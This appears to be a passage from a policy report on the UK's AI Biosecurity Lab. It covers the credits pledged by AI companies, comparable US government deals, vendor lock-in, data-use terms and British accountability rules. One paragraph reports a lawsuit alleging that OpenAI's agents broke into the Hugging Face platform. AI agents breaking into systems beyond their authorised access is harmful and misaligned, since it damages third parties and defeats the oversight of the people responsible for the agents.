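- OpenAI replaced its offer with a 50% discount on token use for 27 months. Agencies pay no platform fee and do not have to spend a minimum amount.
- Anthropic extended its $1 offer to 31 October, as Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported. It then introduced a 40% discount, also with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).
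- Google kept its price of 47 cents per agency until February 2027, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that the agency updated in late November.

An agency that uses $1 million of Claude at list price now pays $600,000 for it, after a year of paying $1. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, warned in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", because staff would by then have built their work around the products. The renewals were milder than her warning suggests. Agencies got large discounts, can leave at any time, and can still choose among several suppliers. But Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, so even a discounted bill could be large.

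At the new prices, an American federal, state or local agency would pay £60 million for Claude usage with a list price of £100 million, the value of Anthropic's credits for the Lab. If OpenAI's 50% discount applied to everything the Lab used, the agency would pay £50 million for the equivalent of OpenAI's £100 million in credits, bringing the total for both companies to £110 million.

The Lab could ask both companies to deduct its usage from its credits at those prices. £100 million would then buy about 15.5 trillion tokens of Claude Fable 5.2, up from 9.3 trillion, or 18.6 trillion tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming the same mix of mostly new input as earlier. This would cost the companies more, but it would be hard for them to argue that the price is unreasonable.

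The Lab would also be a small customer by comparison. Anthropic's announcement put the expected savings from its discount at $1 billion. At 40% off, that implies $2.5 billion of use at list price, or about $1.1 billion a year if the estimate covers the whole agreement. If the Lab spent its Anthropic credits evenly over four years, it would use about $33 million a year, or 3% of that annual figure.

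The American agencies know what they will pay until the end of 2028, but the Cabinet Office did not announce what the Lab will pay once its credits run out. The best time to agree on that price is before the Lab's scientists build their software around the models.

### Paid defence work

The US Defense Department pays for its AI. In June 2025, it gave OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative work. In July, it announced contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million.

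The ceilings were a poor guide to how much the department would spend. When it signed OpenAI's contract, it set aside just under $2 million, or 1% of the maximum, and any further spending depended on later decisions. The department does not appear to have published how much each company received. Anthropic's "up to £100 million" for the Lab could likewise be a poor guide to how much the company will spend.

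Anthropic's contract led to a serious dispute over how the department could use Claude. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law did not yet adequately cover the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that elected governments and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do.

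On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI reached its own agreement on classified work almost immediately. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

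The break did not last in civilian government. Anthropic reported in October that the number of weekly users of its government product had grown about eightfold since February, and that around 500 federal, state and local organisations now used Claude. The new discount came from an agency that the president had told to stop using the company's products eight months earlier.

In the dispute, the Defense Department could not make Anthropic change its rules, despite having a signed contract, a large budget and enormous political power. The Lab, a non-profit that receives its credits as a gift, would have much less influence. Vaccine design is very different from both uses that Anthropic refused, but biosurveillance could be more similar if the Lab wanted to combine health records with data on people's movements. The Lab and Anthropic would benefit from agreeing in writing, before an outbreak,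 which kinds of public health monitoring are acceptable.

### Donated research resources

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the nearest American equivalent to the Lab's credits. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers computing, data and models that their universities could not afford. Other federal agencies and about 25 companies and non-profits contributed.

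OpenAI offered a nationwide US programme up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety and AI's effects on society, plus up to $250,000 of access for universities that mainly serve minority students. Its promise to the Lab is more than 100 times as large. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers API access to Claude.

The largest corporate gifts to the pilot were computing resources rather than finished models. Nvidia promised $30 million, mostly in computing time, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits.

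The pilot supported several hundred projects in its first two years. The most important question about the Lab's credits is how much of them researchers will use. The pilot is the best precedent, but it can't be used to estimate this because the foundation does not appear to have published how much of each company's credits researchers used. The Lab has been promised credits before it has any projects, but it could copy the pilot's practice of requiring researchers to propose a project before they received any resources. This let reviewers match the credits to work that somebody was ready to do.

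The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is much bigger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the data and supercomputers of the 17 national laboratories and use AI to speed up research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including all three companies.

Anthropic promised a multi-year partnership, with access to Claude and a dedicated team of engineers to build tools for the department's scientists. The work includes biology, where Anthropic mentioned early warning of pandemics, detection of biological threats and faster drug discovery. The Cabinet Office later gave the Lab almost the same tasks, and "dedicated technical support" may mean something like that team of engineers.

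Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories immediate access to its AI co-scientist, and planned to add AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext in 2026. In the same month, it promised British scientists priority access to the same four tools. The offer to the laboratories was more useful at the start because DeepMind specified who would get access and which tool they would get first.

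OpenAI signed a memorandum that mainly created a way to agree on later projects. The company had already made a more valuable arrangement in January 2025, when it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for the three nuclear weapons laboratories to use.

A similar copy of GPT-Rosalind at Dstl would protect the Lab against being cut off and reduce the need to send sensitive data to OpenAI. OpenAI might agree to this if the site were secure enough. The US government would probably be harder to persuade, given its June order against Anthropic.

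None of the companies appears to have published results from biosecurity work under the Genesis Mission. This is not very surprising after a year, particularly if some of the work is classified, but it means the mission offers no evidence yet that the Lab's approach will work.

### Credits for medical research in Australia

Anthropic made a similar but much smaller gift in Australia in 2026, promising A$3 million (about £1.5 million) in credits to Australian research institutions, mainly for work on diagnosing and treating disease. It also signed a non-binding memorandum with the Australian government, under which it would share findings about its models' abilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations.

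The maximum for the Lab is more than 60 times the A$3 million in Australian credits. But those credits went to established institutions that already had patients' samples, laboratories and scientists with questions to answer, so they could probably start using Claude within weeks. The sum is also fairly modest for several institutions to share, so there is less risk that most of it will go unused.

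### The agreements side by side

| Arrangement | Recipient | Form | Stated value | Duration | Legally binding? | Main restrictions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, 2026 | Planned British non-profit | Credits, computing, access, support | Up to £200m | Not stated | Terms not public | Company vetting and rules on use | None yet |
| US testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISSI | Models before and after release | None | Not stated | Voluntary | Testing and research | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026; center has since stopped publishing |
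| US token-price deals, 2025 | Federal agencies | AI products | $1 or less per agency | About 13 to 18 months | Yes, once an agency orders | Government users only | Tools available to about 3.5m staff |
| US discount deals, 2026 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | 40% or 50% off token use | $1bn expected saving from Anthropic's | Until December 2028 or January 2029 | Yes, once an agency orders | Government users only | Too early to judge |
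| Pentagon contracts, 2025 | US Defense Department | Paid development work | Up to $200m per company | One year for OpenAI | Yes | Anthropic refused two uses | Total spending not public |
| NAIRR pilot, from 2024 | US researchers and teachers | Credits, computing, access | Up to $1.25m from OpenAI | Began as a two-year pilot | Voluntary gifts | OpenAI's mainly for safety research, Anthropic's for climate | Several hundred projects |
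| Genesis Mission, 2025 | 17 US national laboratories | Access, science tools, engineers | None | Several years for Anthropic | Mainly memoranda | Energy Department research | None found on biosecurity |
| Anthropic in Australia, 2026 | Research institutions | Credits | A$3m | Not stated | Memorandum is not binding | Mainly medical research | Too early to judge |
| UK testing access, from 2023 | AISI | Models before and after release | None | Not stated | No | Testing and research | Joint reports with US testers in 2024 |
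| UK memoranda, 2025 | UK government | Cooperation; priority access from DeepMind | None | 36 months for DeepMind | No | None of note | GOV.UK assistant; ChatGPT for justice staff |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | Researchers in eight countries | Cash and computing | £5.6m from OpenAI | Not stated | Terms not public | Alignment research | 60 grants |
| Nvidia pledge, 2026 | British universities and research groups | Computing | $250m | Five years | Terms not settled at launch | AI safety research | Too early to judge |

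Anthropic's part in the Genesis Mission is the closest match overall because it combines access, engineers and work on biological threats. NAIRR is closer in one respect, because OpenAI gave it credits with a stated value, but NAIRR's researchers worked on hundreds of unrelated projects and did not receive special permission for sensitive biology.

Genesis is a poor comparison mainly because its recipients differ from the Lab. The US national laboratories already have thousands of scientists, some of the world's fastest computers and secure rooms for dangerous work. Claude adds to these resources, and the laboratories would carry on much as before if Anthropic's help proved disappointing. The Lab lacks such resources, so it would depend far more on the companies' services.

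The American laboratories are also less exposed to export controls. But they could still lose access to a company's models, because the president's February order to stop using Anthropic's products applied to the Energy Department too. If that happened, they could use the model at Los Alamos and their own supercomputers, whereas the Lab doesn't yet have any computers of its own.

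## What do the companies gain, and who holds the arrangement to account?

OpenAI has written that it expects to learn from the biologists who use its models, which makes expert feedback the best-documented gain for any of the companies. The companies may also gain publicity, future customers and the goodwill of a government that is deciding how to regulate them, but the evidence for these gains is mostly circumstantial. The government has not announced any requirement to report on whether the companies keep their commitments. British rules on public money could partly fill that gap, depending on how ministers set up the Lab.

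### Stated reasons and likely gains

OpenAI expects powerful biological AI to spread, and wrote in its biodefence plan that it wants trusted partners to build strong defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". This aim is public-spirited, but it also serves the company's interest. An AI-assisted attack would be a disaster for every AI company and would probably lead to strict regulation.

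OpenAI says on the application form for Rosalind Biodefense that it is particularly interested in projects that help it find new uses for AI in the life sciences. It also plans to use lessons from its first partners to improve its safeguards and access rules.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published its reasons for supporting the Lab. HM Treasury called the credits a "vote of confidence" in British leadership, but that is the recipient's account of the companies' motives.

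| Possible gain | Evidence | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower biological risk | OpenAI gives this as its aim | Documented as a motive, not yet as a result |
| Expert feedback on models | OpenAI plans to use partners' lessons | Documented for OpenAI, inferred for the others |
| Reputation | OpenAI publishes partners' statements; ministers praised the Lab | Publicity documented, motive inferred |
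| Future customers | Growing market; OpenAI wants easier government purchasing | Inferred |
| Goodwill from a possible regulator | Timing of the pledges | Inferred |

OpenAI has already used partners in its publicity. It launched Rosalind Biodefense with published statements of support from a co-founder of Fourth Eon Biosecurity and a director at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Lab would be an even better advertisement, since the Cabinet Office calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation.

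The commercial opportunity is much larger than the Lab. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats* cites a forecast that the market for AI in biotechnology will grow from $4.16 billion in 2025 to $22.72 billion in 2035, or about 18% a year. Such forecasts are often wrong, but a drug company would probably trust a method more readily if the Lab had tested it and the MHRA had accepted it.

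OpenAI also wants governments to modernise their "procurement pathways", the procedures they use to buy things, which would help OpenAI sell to them. This is only weak evidence of a sales motive, because OpenAI made the request alongside calls for more spending on testing and manufacturing, and slow purchasing holds up public laboratories.

### Can the companies train their models on the Lab's work?

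Under OpenAI's standard business contract, the customer owns everything the model writes for it, and OpenAI promises not to use the customer's content to develop or improve its services without explicit consent. The version for US federal buyers is stricter. It also bars OpenAI from training any models on the content, except for the customer's own benefit, and from any other use of it "for commercial advantage". The Lab would benefit from asking for the federal wording, because the standard contract is less clear about whether OpenAI could, for example, study the Lab's requests to decide which products to build.

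The protection has some gaps. A company could ask the Lab to consent to training as a condition of the gift, and the government has not published the terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November, also take priority over a customer's own agreement where the two conflict. The Lab's lawyers would need to ensure that a later update could not weaken anything they had negotiated.

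Feedback is probably the largest gap. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, describes a clause that lets OpenAI use customers' feedback without restriction or payment. If a Lab scientist uploads a genetic sequence from sewage, the sequence counts as content, but a message to OpenAI explaining why the model misread it counts as feedback. That message may be worth more to the company than the sequence.

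Anthropic's commercial terms have also ruled out training on business customers' content. It is harder to control what its staff learn from working closely with the Lab. Anthropic now runs its own biology laboratory, and an engineer on loan to the Lab could learn which approaches to a vaccine had failed, which would be useful to a company developing drugs. Google DeepMind's part is mainly joint research, in which both sides normally see the results, so the Lab would need a separate agreement on who can use them.

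The Lab's feedback to the companies is a reasonable trade for the public if it makes the models safer and more accurate. The Lab could make the feedback more useful by sending the same findings to every developer, or by publishing those that would not help an attacker.

### How free credits create dependence

A team that starts with a free model gradually builds its work around that model. Programmers connect it to the Lab's databases and write instructions that avoid its usual mistakes. Scientists then test the whole system on past outbreaks, and officials at UKHSA learn which of its alerts to trust. If the Lab switched to another model, it would have to repeat much of this work.

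When the credits ran out, the Lab would have to compare the savings from a cheaper supplier with the cost of moving:

years to recover the cost = cost of switching ÷ annual saving

Suppose the Lab used £5 million of Claude a year and a rival model could do the same work for £3 million. If switching took ten people one year, at £100,000 each, the Lab would recover the £1 million cost in six months. If switching instead required £6 million of new software and tests, recovering the cost would take three years, and a director with a tight budget might reasonably stay with Claude.

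The size of the pledges makes this more serious. If the Lab used all £200 million over four years, it would get used to £50 million of model use a year. Buying the same amount afterwards would cost about £27.5 million a year even at the discounts American agencies now receive, more than the Lab's £25 million a year of public money. The Lab would have to use AI much less, find new donors or ask ministers for more money. It would also be negotiating with suppliers that knew how much it relied on them.

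The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has studied similar problems in cloud computing. The final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fees for moving data and technical differences between providers made it hard for customers to switch. Fewer than 1% switched each year. But the CMA did not find that committed spending agreements, which give customers a discount for promising to spend a certain amount, were harming competition.

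France's competition authority was more worried about credits. In a 2023 opinion on the cloud sector, it warned that the largest providers' credits for new companies went far beyond an ordinary free trial, and that smaller rivals might not be able to match them. A 2024 French law limited cloud credits to one year and banned providers from requiring exclusivity in return.

The French concern is closer to the Lab's situation, because the Lab has not promised to buy anything. A one-year limit would suit the Lab badly, but a ban on exclusivity would do it no harm.

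Changing language models is also easier than changing cloud providers. A programmer can often send the same question to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, and there may be little data to move. Most of the work is in repeating the tests with the new model.

### Do two suppliers solve the problem?

Having both OpenAI and Anthropic as donors helps the Lab a lot if it compares their models on the same tasks, which it can do without spending money, and keeps the weaker one ready as a backup. Each company would then know that the Lab could switch to the other, which is the best protection against a large price rise.

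This works only if each team can run its work on either model. If the vaccine team built everything on GPT-Rosalind and the detection team on Claude, the Lab would have two suppliers but each team would have only one. Each company also vets its users separately, so users approved by one would still need approval from the other.

Having a second donor does not help companies that gave no credits, such as a British start-up whose model the Lab would have to buy with cash. The arrangement therefore protects the Lab's bargaining position better than it protects competition.

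The Lab could reduce this problem by spending 2% of its public money, or about £500,000 a year, on regular tests of models from other suppliers. It could also keep its instructions, test cases and results in ordinary files on its own computers, so that a new supplier could start from them.

### The conflict of interest

A government that depends on gifts from AI companies may find it harder to regulate them. Even without an explicit threat, ministers could soften a rule, delay a bill or keep quiet about a safety failure to avoid losing the companies' help.

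Goodwill matters more in AI than in most dangerous industries because fewer laws govern it. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), governments have largely not created systems for reviewing AI like those for new medicines and cars. AISI relies on the companies' cooperation to test their models, and two of those companies have now promised up to £200 million in services to a second public project.

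The argument became more pressing on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

A company facing such accusations benefits from being seen as a partner in public safety. However, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May, before the attack, so the programme was not a response to it. The attack could have influenced the size of the October pledge, but there is no public evidence that it did.

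Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, 26 days after the government announced the Lab. The Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the sale at about $81 billion. Anthropic's maximum commitment to the Lab, at list price, is less than 0.2% of that sum, so it would hardly have affected the finances investors were judging. The UK government's endorsement may have been more useful, because the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

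The flotation may not make Anthropic more accountable here. Listed companies must tell investors about anything important to the business, but a £100 million commitment is probably too small to count.

On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The call, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), included independent checks on AI and disclosure of risks and incidents. The pledges evidently did not stop him from asking for things that could be awkward for the companies. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

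The delay suits companies that would rather avoid binding rules, but the Lab is unlikely to be the main cause, because the government already preferred light regulation before it announced the Lab. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, given while she was technology secretary, praised Britain's "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach and welcomed the expansion of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI there. If the companies do influence ministers, it is probably more through the jobs and investment they bring than through the credits.

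AI companies support some regulation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had backed a call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, though companies that make DNA would bear most of the cost. A good test of the Lab's independence would be whether its scientists felt as free to recommend mandatory rules for AI models as for DNA orders.

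### Could the government get these models any other way?

Supporters of the arrangement can reply that there is no other route. Britain has no equivalent model of its own, and a law ordering American companies to hand over their best biological capabilities would be hard to enforce. Waiting is also risky. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

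This is a strong argument for accepting trusted access, which is not for sale at any published price. It is a much weaker argument for accepting the credits, because the government can buy model use like any other customer. If the Lab needed £10 million of model use a year, split evenly between the two companies, four years of use would cost £40 million at list price. With the discounts that American agencies receive, it would cost £22 million, less than a fifth of the extra money that AISI received in the Budget package.

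Paying for the credits would make ministers less indebted to the companies, but it could take money from the Lab's experiments. Accepting the credits is reasonable if the government publishes the terms and keeps the officials who manage the gift out of decisions about regulating the companies. The government has not announced either safeguard.

By early December 2026, no named critic or independent supporter of the companies' deal with the Lab appeared to have published a view. Stan quoted no outside critic on the day of the announcement. The named supporters are ministers, such as Narayan, who told HM Treasury that the Lab would be "a major new global institution". The government has published little for experts to assess, so their silence doesn't mean they approve.

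### Which British rules could apply?

Because the Lab is independent, several of the rules that normally apply to public bodies may not apply to it. Whether they do depends less on its non-profit status than on who controls it, who funds it and what it does.

Under the Treasury's guide, *Managing Public Money*, government bodies should record the gifts they receive and estimate their value. The guide would not automatically cover an independent non-profit, but the Office for National Statistics can classify an organisation as part of government if ministers control it, whatever its legal form.

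If the Lab became a registered charity, it would have to publish accounts under charity accounting rules. These require it to value donated services at what it would have paid for something equally useful, which could be well below list price. The accounts might therefore contain the first independent estimate of what the credits are worth to the Lab.

The Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to follow set procedures, usually including open competition, when they award larger contracts. It does not cover a true gift, but if the Lab promised something valuable in return, such as data or future purchases, the arrangement could resemble a contract.

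The Act covers non-commercial organisations that are mostly publicly funded or under public control. If credits don't count as funding, the Lab is almost entirely publicly funded. If they count at face value, the £100 million of public money is only a third of the total, and the Act might not cover the Lab unless ministers controlled its board. That would be an odd result, because two suppliers could free the Lab from having to hold a competition between them by giving it enough credits.

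Even if the Act applies, a public body can sometimes buy more from an existing supplier without a competition when switching would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. Dependence on free credits could so give the Lab a legal reason not to invite rivals to bid. The Lab could avoid this by designing its systems to work with several models from the start.

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 covers public support that gives a particular business an advantage. A company's gift to the Lab is not a subsidy, because the company is giving support rather than receiving it. The £100 million of public money probably isn't one either, if the Lab does research for general benefit and sells nothing. But a non-profit that sells services can count as a business under the Act. If the Lab designed a vaccine for one drug company at no charge, that help could also be a subsidy to the company.

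**Audit.** The National Audit Office examines government spending for Parliament. It can review how the responsible department handles the £100 million, but its right to inspect the Lab's own records is less certain. The government could settle this by making auditors' access a condition of the Lab's grant. The condition would need to cover the use of credits, or the auditors might see only a third of the promised support.

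The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to public bodies named in the law and to companies wholly owned by the public sector. An independent non-profit would probably fall outside it unless ministers added it. Parliament set a precedent for exclusion in 2022, when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, without making it subject to the Act.

People could still ask the Cabinet Office, UKHSA or Dstl for any agreements and letters they hold. Officials might refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interests, but under both exemptions they must consider whether the public interest favours disclosure. Journalists may have a better chance of obtaining the agreements now, while officials are negotiating them, than after the Lab takes over the relationship.

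### Figures that would let outsiders check delivery

A short annual statement could answer most questions about delivery without revealing sensitive science. It would need to include:

- **Credits issued, used and expired, for each company.** The amount issued could greatly overstate what the Lab received.
- **The price charged per million tokens.** Without it, nobody could tell whether the Lab was paying more from its balance than an American agency would pay in cash.
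- **The value assigned to staff time and access.** This would show how much of Anthropic's maximum was left for using its models.
- **Days without access.** The figure should include both interruptions and the wait for new models after comparable American laboratories had received them.
- **Results that passed an independent test.** These should cover both detection and countermeasures.

OpenAI has accepted the principle behind the last of these. In its biodefence plan, it lists earlier warning and more effective countermeasures among its goals and writes that its work "should be measured against those outcomes". The Lab could write the same measures into its agreements with all the companies before using its first credit.
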